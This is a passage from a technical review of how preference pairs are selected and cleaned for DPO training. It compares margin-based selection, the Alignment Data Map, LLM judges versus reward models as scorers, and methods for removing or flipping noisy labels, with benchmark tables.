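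Their method needs only one label per pair, on one aspect. They train a small reward model for each aspect, with a correction for length, and use these models to estimate the margins on the other aspects. The margins are scaled from −1 to 1, with positive values favouring the chosen response. Suppose a pair's label is for instruction-following. If its margins on the other three aspects are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, its support is their sum, 1.9, and it is probably kept. A pair with margins of −0.7, −0.3 and 0.2 has a support of −0.8 and is probably dropped. High support requires wide margins on several aspects, so this method also favours clear pairs.

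Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on the 30% of UltraFeedback pairs that had the most support. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 26.1%, compared with 19.6% for a random 30% of pairs and 21.1% for all pairs. Filtering with one overall reward model gave 23.3%, so separating the aspects seems to have helped.

The team also raised the share of conflicting labels from 10% to 30%. The result fell from 21.1 to 16.4 with all the pairs, but only from 26.1 to 24.7 with the selected pairs. Training on the most conflicting pairs left the model worse than before DPO. The same thing happened on private data from Taobao Live, a shopping service.

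### Implicit and external margins

Qi and colleagues justify choosing pairs with small gaps by the factor $\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)$ in DPO's updates, which shrinks as the implicit margin grows. The model should therefore learn more from close pairs than from pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

But that margin comes from the model being trained and starts at zero for every pair, so a pair with an external margin of 0.2 initially gets the same factor as one with an external margin of 4. The factors diverge only as the model learns some pairs faster than others.

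Qi and colleagues used a separate selector to calculate their margins as implicit rewards, so these margins were also external to the model in training. A small gap in one model doesn't guarantee a large update in another. The factor is also only part of the update. The rest depends on how the probabilities of the two responses change with the model's parameters, and for two nearly identical responses those effects largely cancel.

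Taken literally, the argument favours pairs that the model ranks against the label, rather than pairs with gaps near zero, because the factor is largest for them. These pairs are valuable if the label is right and harmful if it is wrong. Deng and colleagues found that training loss fell as fast on pairs with very negative margins as on pairs with very positive ones, so a model learns bad preferences as easily as good ones.

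They also found only a weak correlation between implicit and external margins on UltraFeedback. Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. By contrast, implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely. A pair that is close under a reward model may therefore be clear under an implicit reward, and conflicting findings about "small margins" may come from different pairs.

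The setting $\beta$ affects how long clear pairs remain useful. If training has widened the gap between the two log-probability ratios to 30, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives an implicit margin of 3 and a factor of 0.05, so the pair has almost stopped contributing. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the factor is 0.43. Deng and colleagues used this lower setting to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 selected pairs and matched the result from a full dataset 20 times as large.

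### Why the results conflict

The difference between implicit and external margins explains less of the conflict between Deng and colleagues' results and Qi and colleagues' than it first seems to. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, pairs near zero did badly on both kinds of margin, and pairs with very negative implicit margins, which Qi and colleagues keep first, did much worse. Both teams used UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues' selector had also had far more preference training, so when its margin contradicted a label, the label should have been wrong more often. Keeping those pairs first should therefore have made their selection worse.

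Their results still deserve some weight because they also tested a clear-pair rule, which kept pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty. Its length-corrected win rate was no better than random selection's on any of the four datasets. But until a repeat of the experiment separates near-zero gaps from negative ones, the results are weak evidence for close pairs in the ordinary sense.

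Label noise explains more of the pattern. It fits Lin and colleagues' repeated labels, and it explains why Zhang and colleagues' method helped more as they added conflicts. It is harder to apply to Xiao and colleagues' close pairs, because ArmoRM supplied both the scores and the labels, so the labels always matched the scores. ArmoRM may still have ranked many of those pairs differently from the final evaluator. The model may also have been unable to distinguish the responses in the closest pairs, since the training loss on those pairs stopped falling early.

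The source of the responses could matter too. Deng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs, taken either from UltraFeedback or from a variant with responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of the rules they compared keeps close pairs, though it judges closeness with a text-based measure instead of a reward. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates:

| Model in training | Responses | Random | Similar responses | Widest external margin |
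|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model after fine-tuning | UltraFeedback | 12.3 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| Base model after fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.6 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 22.7 | 28.2 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Its own | 31.5 | 35.0 | 35.1 |

The model being trained seems to matter more than the source of the responses. Clear pairs were much better than close ones for the base model, but the two kinds did about equally well for the Instruct model, whether or not the responses were its own. Meta had already trained the Instruct model on preferences, so it may have had less to learn from clear pairs. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from four settings and uses a different definition of closeness. Earlier preference training also doesn't explain Qi and colleagues' results, since their Tulu model had none.

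Another difference is that Yang and colleagues chose which pairs to label, while the other selection experiments filtered pairs that already had labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a reliable scorer's scores for two responses differ by 4, its ranking will match about 98% of human labels. A developer could train on such a pair without buying a label and spend the money on closer pairs, preferably on several labels for each.

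## Which signal picks the best training set?

Most experiments on close and clear pairs used one kind of scorer, so they can't show which scorer is best. Lee and colleagues compared an LLM judge, a reward model and similarity to a reference answer as scorers, keeping the selection rule, prompts and preference labels the same. Most other comparisons also used the scorer to label the pairs, which makes it hard to separate good selection from good labelling.

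### The Alignment Data Map

Lee and colleagues' Alignment Data Map places each prompt on a chart with two axes. If a prompt has $n$ responses with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, its quality is their mean and its variability is their variance:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - \mu)^2$$

With two responses, each score lies half the margin from the mean, so a margin of $\Delta$ gives a variability of $\Delta^2/4$. Sorting prompts by variability therefore gives the same order as sorting them by the size of the margin. Squaring removes the margin's sign, so variability doesn't show whether the scorer agrees with the label.

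With four responses per prompt, as in UltraFeedback, the gap between the best and worst scores does not fully determine the variability. Four goldfish poems that score 8, 8, 4 and 4 have a variability of 4, while four that score 8, 6, 6 and 4 have a variability of 2. Both sets have an average of 6 and a gap of 4 points.

The map has three regions of about equal size. The high-variability region contains the third of prompts with the most variable scores, whatever their quality. Lee and colleagues split the remaining prompts into low-quality and high-quality regions. They expected the high-quality region to be the best training data because its responses are good and hard to tell apart. This region leaves out good prompts with variable scores, so it differs from the top third by quality.

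### Results by model and training method

The UltraFeedback experiments used 19,579 prompts, so each region held about 6,500. In the main experiment, a response's score was the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of an answer by GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues trained fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B for three epochs, with DPO or SimPO. These are the AlpacaEval win rates:

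| Training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, SimPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.30 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Random third | 6.82 | 4.77 | 13.47 | 4.90 |
| High-variability region | 6.86 | 5.03 | 8.59 | 4.23 |
| Low-quality region | 7.20 | 5.20 | 11.55 | 5.17 |
| High-quality region | 6.65 | 5.79 | 17.73 | 25.24 |
| All prompts | 6.81 | 5.32 | 18.19 | 17.54 |

The high-quality region beat a random third by 20.3 points on Llama with SimPO and by 4.3 points with DPO. On Mistral, it led by 1.0 point with SimPO and trailed by 0.2 with DPO.

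Much of the 20-point lead comes from the random third's poor result. SimPO barely improved Llama with it, scoring 4.90, although DPO reached 13.47 with a random third of the same data. Lee and colleagues used the original SimPO paper's training settings for every subset. With a third of the prompts, the model probably got a third of the updates, and a higher learning rate or more epochs might have raised the random baseline's score substantially. Undertraining wouldn't explain why the high-quality region did so well with the same number of updates, but the possibility makes 4.90 a poor estimate of what random selection can achieve.

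Lee and colleagues also repeated one set of experiments with three random seeds. They describe these as the SimPO runs on Llama, but the numbers match the DPO column. Training on all the data gave an average score of 18.03, and training on the high-quality region gave 16.77. These are close to the DPO figures of 18.19 and 17.73, while the region's SimPO figure is 25.24. The repeats therefore support a smaller claim, that with DPO the high-quality region beat a random third of the data (13.19) by 3.6 points, with standard deviations below 1 point. The region did not beat all the data, and its win rates on the other two benchmarks were about the same as the random third's.

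The high-variability region was clearly worse than random selection for Llama with DPO, in both the first run and the repeats. This seems to contradict the good results Deng and colleagues got from wide margins, but their signed margins favoured pairs on which the scorer agreed with the label. The high-variability region ignores the margin's direction and also includes prompts with poor responses. Lee and colleagues give another reason. In their SimPO training curves, the model already ranked most of the high-variability pairs correctly at the start, so it had little left to learn from them. Its accuracy on the high-quality region started low and rose steadily.

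### The three signals compared

The comparison of signals used Llama trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback data. The reward model was ArmoRM, and the judge scores were the GPT-4 ratings included in the dataset. All three columns show win rates, measured against GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first two benchmarks. Evol-Instruct is a set of instructions of varying difficulty.

| Training data | MT-Bench | Evol-Instruct | AlpacaEval |
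|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 23.4 | 3.95 |
| Random third | 33.1 | 30.2 | 4.90 |
| High-quality region, ArmoRM | 52.8 | 49.3 | 27.59 |
| High-quality region, reference similarity | 50.9 | 47.9 | 25.24 |
| High-quality region, GPT-4 judge | 48.4 | 47.7 | 16.28 |
| All prompts | 47.5 | 44.7 | 17.54 |

ArmoRM came first on all three benchmarks, but its lead over reference similarity is small. On AlpacaEval it is 2.4 points, about what chance could produce with 805 questions. The judge trailed on AlpacaEval by too much for the choice of questions to explain. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 conversations, the judge was about 4 points behind ArmoRM, and on Evol-Instruct it was level with reference similarity. When GPT-4o graded MT-Bench replies one at a time, the model trained on all the data did best, scoring 5.42 out of 10, while the models trained on selected sets scored 5.01 to 5.23.

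Each figure comes from a single training run, and Lee and colleagues reported the best result they saw during training. They repeated runs with different seeds only for DPO, so it is unknown how much the SimPO figures would vary. The broad pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because with all three signals, training on the high-quality region gave an AlpacaEval score of at least 16, while training on either of the other two regions gave a score between 4 and 6. The choice of region evidently mattered more in this experiment than the choice of signal.

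The comparison may also be biased against the GPT-4 judge, though the size of the effect is unknown. GPT-4's ratings determine the preference labels in UltraFeedback, so choosing prompts on which those ratings vary little also selects labels based on small differences. If GPT-4 rated two responses 4.75 and 4.5, the dataset records the first as preferred, but that label could easily be wrong. ArmoRM or an embedding model may score two responses similarly when GPT-4 rated them quite differently, so their selections can include more reliable labels.

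ArmoRM had an advantage because its training data included UltraFeedback's ratings. Of the three signals, reference similarity is closest to what a developer would have before buying labels.

A weakness of the study by Lee and colleagues is that GPT-4o models both wrote the references and evaluated the results. That overlap probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the ArmoRM selection did at least as well without any references from GPT-4o. Answer length is another possible explanation, because the study used AlpacaEval's plain win rate, which doesn't correct for long answers.

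### Quality and variability apart

To see whether the map needs both axes, Lee and colleagues trained Llama with SimPO on a third of the prompts chosen by one axis alone. They also took a random half of the less variable prompts, which keeps variability low without selecting for quality. The scores are reference similarities:

| Third used for training | MT-Bench | Evol-Instruct | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
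| Random | 33.1 | 30.2 | 4.90 |
| Highest quality | 42.8 | 36.7 | 4.82 |
| Lowest variability | 40.3 | 36.5 | 6.30 |
| Random half of the less variable prompts | 40.9 | 38.3 | 8.62 |
| High-quality region | 50.9 | 47.9 | 25.24 |

Each axis helped on MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct, and the combination did best everywhere. Lee and colleagues conclude that selection needs both.

The AlpacaEval result for quality alone is strange, though. If quality and variability were independent, about two thirds of the highest-quality prompts would also be in the high-quality region. The two training sets would then mostly overlap, yet one produced a win rate of 4.82 and the other 25.24. Replacing a third of the prompts could have this effect if the replaced prompts were very harmful to training. A simpler explanation is that SimPO with these settings is close to a threshold where small changes in the data determine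 whether the model learns much.

The DPO results are more consistent. Choosing less variable prompts made almost no difference by itself. Training on a random half of them scored 13.73 on AlpacaEval, compared with 13.47 for a random third of all the data. Selecting for quality as well raised the score to 17.73. On MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct, the set chosen for quality scored within half a point of the set that ignored it.

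### Tests with human preferences

Preference-Dissection, which has human labels, offers little support for the map. Llama started at 3.95 on AlpacaEval:

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 4.45 | 4.17 |
| High-variability region | 4.26 | 4.75 |
| Low-quality region | 4.81 | 4.75 |
| High-quality region | 4.98 | 4.83 |
| All prompts | 4.74 | 4.66 |

The high-quality region scored highest in both columns, but it beat the random third by only 0.5 and 0.7 points, which is four or five questions out of 805. With DPO, a random half of the less variable prompts did slightly better, at 5.11. The full dataset also improved the model by less than a point, so this was a weak test. With these settings, 5,240 prompts may be too few to train on, however well a developer selects from them.

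Lee and colleagues used the same dataset to compare the reference scores with human preferences. People preferred the response closer to GPT-4o's answer in about 68% of pairs. On other pairs from Chatbot Arena, Chang and colleagues matched human preferences slightly more often than this using BLEU with a GPT-4o reference, and slightly less often by always picking the longer response.

The 68% figure measures agreement on the choice between two responses to the same prompt. The map also ranks prompts by their mean score, and the figure doesn't test that ranking.

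The gains were also small in a test with images. Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on VLFeedback, whose preference labels come from models. Training on the high-quality region beat training on a random third of the data by 0.8 percentage points on the MMBench benchmark and 0.6 points on MMMU.

### A judge and a reward model as labellers

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM judge with a reward model as the source of scores for labelling preference pairs. The name stands for annotations, instructions and response pairs, which the team varied one at a time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO, usually on 30,000 pairs. The responses came from that model and other open models.

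The reward model was a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which then led RewardBench with a score of 94.3. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored 84.0. Even so, pairs built from the judge's grades produced the better model on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

He and colleagues conclude that RewardBench may undervalue judges, but the prompt could also explain their result. They report giving both scorers the same prompt, which asks for a grade from 0 to 9. A reward model of this kind is designed to score ordinary conversations and never prints a grade, so the extra instructions may have made its scores worse. Someone would need to repeat the comparison with plain conversations before a developer could rely on it.

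How the team asked for grades made a larger difference. The simplest prompt worked best. It showed the judge one response and asked for a number, without criteria or an explanation. The resulting model averaged 43.5, compared with 41.5 when the judge graded two responses together and 40.3 with the most elaborate prompt, which added guidelines, explanations and questions written for the task. The model averaged 34.0 before DPO. When Qwen2.5-72B replaced Llama as the judge, the simplest prompt again worked best, and the resulting model averaged 43.4.

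He and colleagues also tried the finer scores that Wang, Zhang and Choi recommend for judging accuracy, but these produced worse training data. The single most likely grade beat the probability-weighted mean by 1.4 points and the average of five sampled grades by 1.9. He and colleagues suggest that sampling and the way the model splits text into tokens add noise to the finer scores. Ties could also be responsible, because a pair with equal whole-number grades has no winner and drops out. Means are rarely equal, so more near-ties may have entered the training data.

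### Consistent prompts in AIR

He and colleagues also selected prompts by the variance in grades across five responses to each prompt. They compared prompts with a variance of up to 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, and above 3. The low-variance prompts gave the best results on every benchmark, with gains of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. Their results were also 2.2 points higher on average than those from prompts that two judges had rated excellent for clarity and detail. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, low-variance prompts gave the best results on all but one benchmark.

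Findings that favour low-variance prompts don't show that near-ties make the best pairs, because a low-variance prompt can still supply a fairly clear pair. Five responses graded 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 have a variance of only 1.04, but a developer can pair the 9 with the 7 or the 6. In AIR, margins of 2 or 3 worked best, beating margins of 1 by an average of 1.3 points and margins of 4 or more by 5.4.

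Quality may account for some of the benefit of low variance, because grades stop at 9 and prompts whose responses all get high grades therefore have low variance. The quality of the chosen response had a large effect even when margins were similar. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points on average.

A final experiment adds the changes one after another, with 14,000 pairs at each step, and gives some idea of what low variance contributes once quality is already high:

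| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Pairs graded together, no selection | 40.4 |
| Responses graded separately | 42.2 |
| Also margins of 2 or 3 | 42.6 |
| Also high scores for the chosen response | 44.0 |
| Also one of the model's own responses in each pair | 44.6 |
| Also low-variance prompts | 45.7 |

Low variance added 1.1 points at the last step. He et al. give no error ranges for these figures, and taking the steps in a different order could change how much of the gain is attributed to each.

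When a pool mixes responses from the model in training with responses from other models, a scorer that strongly favors the other models' writing could make training less effective. In one experiment, the chosen response always came from another model and the rejected one from the model in training. DPO then lowered the average over three benchmarks from 16.9 to 15.9, but raised it to 29.4 when the chosen response could come from either source. Scoring by similarity to a GPT-4o answer might cause this problem if the pool contains responses from models that write like GPT-4o.

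### Later comparisons

*AIR*'s ranking of judges above reward models did not hold in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two responses to each of about 130,000 prompts from real users. A scorer chose the preferred response in each pair, and for the reward models the researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the widest score gaps. They then trained the same model on these pairs with DPO.

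All the judge versions used Qwen2.5-72B. One averaged its grades for four aspects, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Another averaged 25 sampled grades from 0 to 100 for the response as a whole. The paper's own method gives the judge a list of yes-or-no requirements for each prompt and adds small programs for requirements that code can check. The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected, and IFEval measures how often a response obeys all the explicit constraints in a prompt:

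| Scorer | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 36.2 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 41.5 | 55.1 | 68.0 |
| ArmoRM | 38.1 | 50.8 | 70.2 |
| Judge, four aspects | 38.7 | 52.8 | 69.1 |
| Judge, one overall grade | 33.4 | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| Judge and programs, checklist | 37.1 | 54.6 | 72.6 |

Skywork did far better than the judge when the judge gave one overall grade, and training on that judge's pairs lowered the model's AlpacaEval score. When the same judge graded four aspects, it did slightly better than ArmoRM on both chat benchmarks, though that run also used a lower final learning rate. Changing the judge's instructions changed the AlpacaEval score by 5 points, more than the gap between Skywork and the better of these two judge prompts. Shi and colleagues likewise got a small judge to match ArmoRM by giving it reference answers.

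The conflict with *AIR* is more likely due to the responses than to the choice of judge model, since Qwen2.5-72B worked well there too. *AIR* used responses from many models, so some differences in quality were probably large. Here one model wrote both responses in each pair, and a single overall grade often couldn't tell them apart. For example, when asked for a Spanish translation, the model produced one correct answer and one string of fragments in several languages, and the judge gave both 100.

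Skywork's scores have the opposite problem. Skywork scored the good translation 25.5 points above the garbled one, but it also scored one sentence using the word "dense" 25.1 points above another, although both were fine. A rule that keeps the pairs with the widest gaps would treat these two pairs almost the same.

Every scorer except the checklist lowered the strict IFEval score. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard would pick Skywork and might not notice that the model had become worse at following exact instructions.

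A newer kind of scorer combines features of judges and reward models. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains small judges on preference labels. The judge lists the differences between two responses, sets aside those that don't matter, usually including length and formatting, then turns the rest into criteria and picks a winner. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on pairs labelled by the 8-billion-parameter judge, scored 42.5 on AlpacaEval and 56.4 on Arena-Hard, about a point higher on each than with Skywork. However, the figures for Skywork, ArmoRM and the older judges are identical to those in the checklist paper, so they don't appear to be new runs, and a one-point lead over another team's results is weak evidence. The judge also picks a winner without giving each response an overall score, so it can't supply the quality axis of a data map.

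Recent work uses LLM judges from the past year, but not in a three-way comparison like Lee and colleagues'. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of models, uses gpt-oss-120b to grade responses from 1 to 10. For general helpfulness data, it keeps examples in which the best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which tests selection against random sampling, uses GPT-5 judges to label pairs and evaluate models.

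The judge's poor result in Lee and colleagues' comparison therefore applies to GPT-4 ratings from 2023. Repeating the comparison with a current judge would require about 78,000 grades, one for each response to the 19,579 prompts. It would also need preference labels from a different source.

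## Can the scores find wrong labels?

Developers can also use scores to check existing labels. If an LLM judge, reward model or reference-based score ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, the developer can clean the data by removing the pair or flipping its label. But the disagreement doesn't show whether the label or the scorer is wrong, and if the two responses are nearly equal, neither ranking means much.

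### How unreliable the labels are

Labelling errors are more likely on some pairs than others. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that labellers tend to agree when one response plainly breaks an instruction, for example when a sentence in a goldfish poem starts with the wrong letter. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) expect more mistakes on responses that are long or hard to follow, so in *When Human Preferences Flip* they estimate each pair's error probability from its length, predictability and implicit rewards.

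Estimates of the overall error rate vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts 39.0% of Anthropic-HH as noisy, but 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Such counts depend on what a study treats as noise, and people can disagree for legitimate reasons.

The damage from wrong labels is uncertain too. Xu, Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 10% increase in flipped labels lowered the win rate by 30%. But in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), DPO still improved a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model after the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in Anthropic-HH. Three people compared responses to 100 prompts and preferred the DPO model to the original 62.6% of the time. A loss that corrects for noise raised this to 67.6%. DPO can tolerate many random errors as long as most labels are correct,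 because random errors partly cancel out, unlike systematic errors such as a consistent preference for longer answers.

### PrefCleanBench

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) present PrefCleanBench, the broadest test of cleaning. They applied 13 cleaning methods to Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They then trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. Flipping a label therefore changes both stages, because the model also learns to imitate the response that the labeller rejected.

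Three of the rules use an LLM judge or reward models to find suspect labels:

- GPT-4o grades both responses from 1 to 10, and a label is suspect if the rejected response gets the higher grade.
- Six public reward models vote on each label. In the majority version, at least four must rank the rejected response higher. In the unanimous version, all six must.
- Eight models trained on the dataset itself supply an average reward margin, and the pairs with the lowest margins are suspect.

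The other methods use heuristics. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much the prompt helps a model predict the response:

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{ppl}(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}(y)}$$

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is a response's perplexity given the prompt, divided by its perplexity without the prompt. An IFD above 1 means that the prompt doesn't help the model predict the response. One version of the method removes pairs whose chosen response has a very low IFD or one above 1. Another compares the IFD of the chosen and rejected responses. Two other methods don't use the labels. They tag each prompt by meaning, then one keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags and the other keeps 6,000 prompts with diverse tags.

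Yeh and Li scored the trained models' responses with a reward model that had no part in the cleaning. These are the average rewards, which are comparable only within a column:

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
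| Reward margin, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward margin, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Most tags | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Diverse tags | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
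| IFD, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| IFD difference, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with the majority vote of the reward models gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with GPT-4o's judgments helped on three of the datasets and hurt on HelpSteer2.

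Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each model with the one trained on uncleaned data, on 200 prompts per dataset. They count ties as wins, so two equally good models would score above 50%. The models trained on data cleaned by majority voting with removal scored 65–77%. On Anthropic-HH, the model trained after the judge's removals scored only 49%, even though GPT-4o did both the cleaning and the evaluation, so its small gain in reward there is doubtful.

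Yeh and Li conclude that several judges work better than one. When the single judge and the committee disagreed on a pair, they found that the two responses were usually similar in quality, and sometimes both harmful. They argue that a single judge keeps about half of these bad pairs by chance, while a committee gives mixed votes and removes more of them. But if six models vote at random, at least four oppose the label only 34% of the time, so the committee should remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge.

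The committee's advantage could have other causes. GPT-4o graded each pair in only one order during cleaning, so position bias may have affected its grades. The committee's six models were also specialised reward models, and one of them, ArmoRM, had been trained on data from three of the four datasets. Using more models isn't enough by itself, because the reward-margin method averaged eight and did much worse. Those eight were trained on the labels they were supposed to check, so they probably learned some of the same mistakes.

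One result on PKU-SafeRLHF is hard to explain by label noise. Removing no pairs gave a reward of 6.318, removing the pairs selected by unanimous vote gave 3.273, and removing the larger set selected by majority vote, which includes all of those pairs, gave 8.478. Training on this dataset may vary a lot from run to run, and Yeh and Li give no error ranges for the table.

### Removal and flipping

Five of the rules have both a removal and a flipping version, which allows 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal gave the higher reward in 16 of the 20. Flipping beat the uncleaned data in only three, once by 0.005.

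The loss that Xu, Ye and colleagues propose helps to explain why. Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the labelled order of the two responses, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the label is flipped:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss for the pair when $\varepsilon$ is 0, and the loss with the label reversed when $\varepsilon$ is 1. At 0.5, the $p$ terms cancel and the loss is constant, so the pair has no effect on training, as if the developer had removed it. Removing a pair is therefore right when its label has about an even chance of being wrong, and flipping the label makes sense only when it is almost certainly wrong.

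A simple calculation shows how rarely a single scorer provides that certainty. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong and that each scorer ranks 75% of pairs correctly, with independent mistakes:

| A label is suspect if | Suspect labels | Share of these that are wrong | Wrong labels after removal | Wrong labels after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer disagrees | 35% | 43% | 8% | 25% |
| At least four of six disagree | 20% | 85% | 4% | 6% |
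| All six disagree | 4% | 99% | 17% | 16% |

With one scorer, flipping raises the share of wrong labels from 20% to 25%, because it replaces the original labels with the scorer's. Flipping also did harm in PrefCleanBench, where using the GPT-4o judge to flip labels lowered the reward on all four datasets. Flipping a label only when all the scorers disagree with it is safe but misses most of the wrong labels. Real reward models share many of their mistakes, so a committee of six will do worse than the results in the table.

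Some pairs also have faults that flipping can't repair. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote opposed and 50 that it kept. Many of the opposed pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product information, and the responses tended to be generic or made up. Removing such a pair gets rid of the poor prompt and responses, which flipping would leave in the data.

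Flipping labels by vote did help on Anthropic-HH, where it raised the reward from 6.001 to 7.010 with a majority vote and to 6.842 with a unanimous one. More of that dataset's suspect labels may simply be reversed, which would fit the high estimates of its noise.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) argue in *PLC-DPO* that removal wastes pairs that a developer could correct. Their method starts with ordinary DPO, then compares each pair's implicit reward margin with the recent average during training. A margin far above average counts as evidence that the label is correct, and one far below average as evidence that it is reversed. A pair near the average may be a tie, for which a third loss discourages a strong preference either way. The method uses the comparison to weight and combine the losses for these three cases rather than choosing one.

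PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Its lead over ROPO, which combines filtering with a noise-aware loss, was less consistent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the evaluator and Qwen2.5-7B as the model in training, PLC-DPO scored 56.75% and ROPO 56.50% on AlpacaEval 2, though the gap on another benchmark was 6 points. PLC-DPO needs no outside scorer, but without one, a model that has learned a wrong preference could start reversing correct labels. Cho and colleagues checked for this problem and report that the method was stable.

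### Other models, algorithms and evaluators

Yeh and Li repeated the majority vote with removal on four more base models. This table shows how much it changed the average reward compared with the uncleaned data:

| Base model | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.09 | +0.11 | +2.65 | −0.16 |
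| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | −0.05 | +1.43 | 0.00 |
| phi-2 | +0.66 | −0.07 | +1.63 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.42 | +0.05 | +2.71 | −0.12 |

Voting improves every model on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, only Llama-3-8B shows a gain above 0.11. The claim that voting helps on all four datasets therefore depends on results from one base model.

The result depends less on the training algorithm. Across seven algorithms other than DPO, training on the cleaned data gave Llama-3-8B a higher reward in 26 of 28 tests. One of the seven, rDPO, already corrects for label noise, but cleaning still raised the reward on every dataset.

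Much of this evaluation used a reward model that wasn't one of the six voters, but reward models have similar weaknesses, including a bias toward length and formatting. Removing the pairs that six reward models voted against could therefore raise the scores from a seventh without improving the responses. Yeh and Li rescored the main experiment with two more reward models. Majority voting with removal came first in six of the eight combinations of scorer and dataset. On UltraFeedback, one of the new scorers ranked the model trained on uncleaned data above all 13 alternatives.

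GPT-4o's comparisons provide partial support from outside this family of scorers. Yeh and Li checked these comparisons against human judgments on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts and report high agreement, but the check covered only one dataset and one cleaning method.

Removing more pairs didn't reliably help. Yeh and Li tried removing the 10, 20, 30 and 40% of pairs with the lowest reward margins. On UltraFeedback, the average reward fell steadily, from 4.109 with all the pairs to 3.731 with 40% removed. On Anthropic-HH, it went up and down without a clear pattern. The main table uses whichever share worked best, so it makes the reward-margin method and two of the IFD methods look better than they are.

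Selecting data by prompt tags, which ignores the labels, gave a higher reward on Anthropic-HH than cleaning with GPT-4o. It kept only the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, out of 160,800 training pairs. Better prompts or the much shorter training could explain the higher reward. None of the 13 methods in PrefCleanBench removes pairs at random, so its results don't separate the benefit of finding wrong labels from the effect of using less data.

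### Labels that contradict a reward model

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked the labels in five open DPO datasets with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In four of them (UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, and two mixtures called TuluDPO and ORPO), FsfairX scored the rejected response higher in 20–30% of pairs. It contradicted fewer labels in the fifth, a set of code pairs in which the rejected version contains deliberate bugs.

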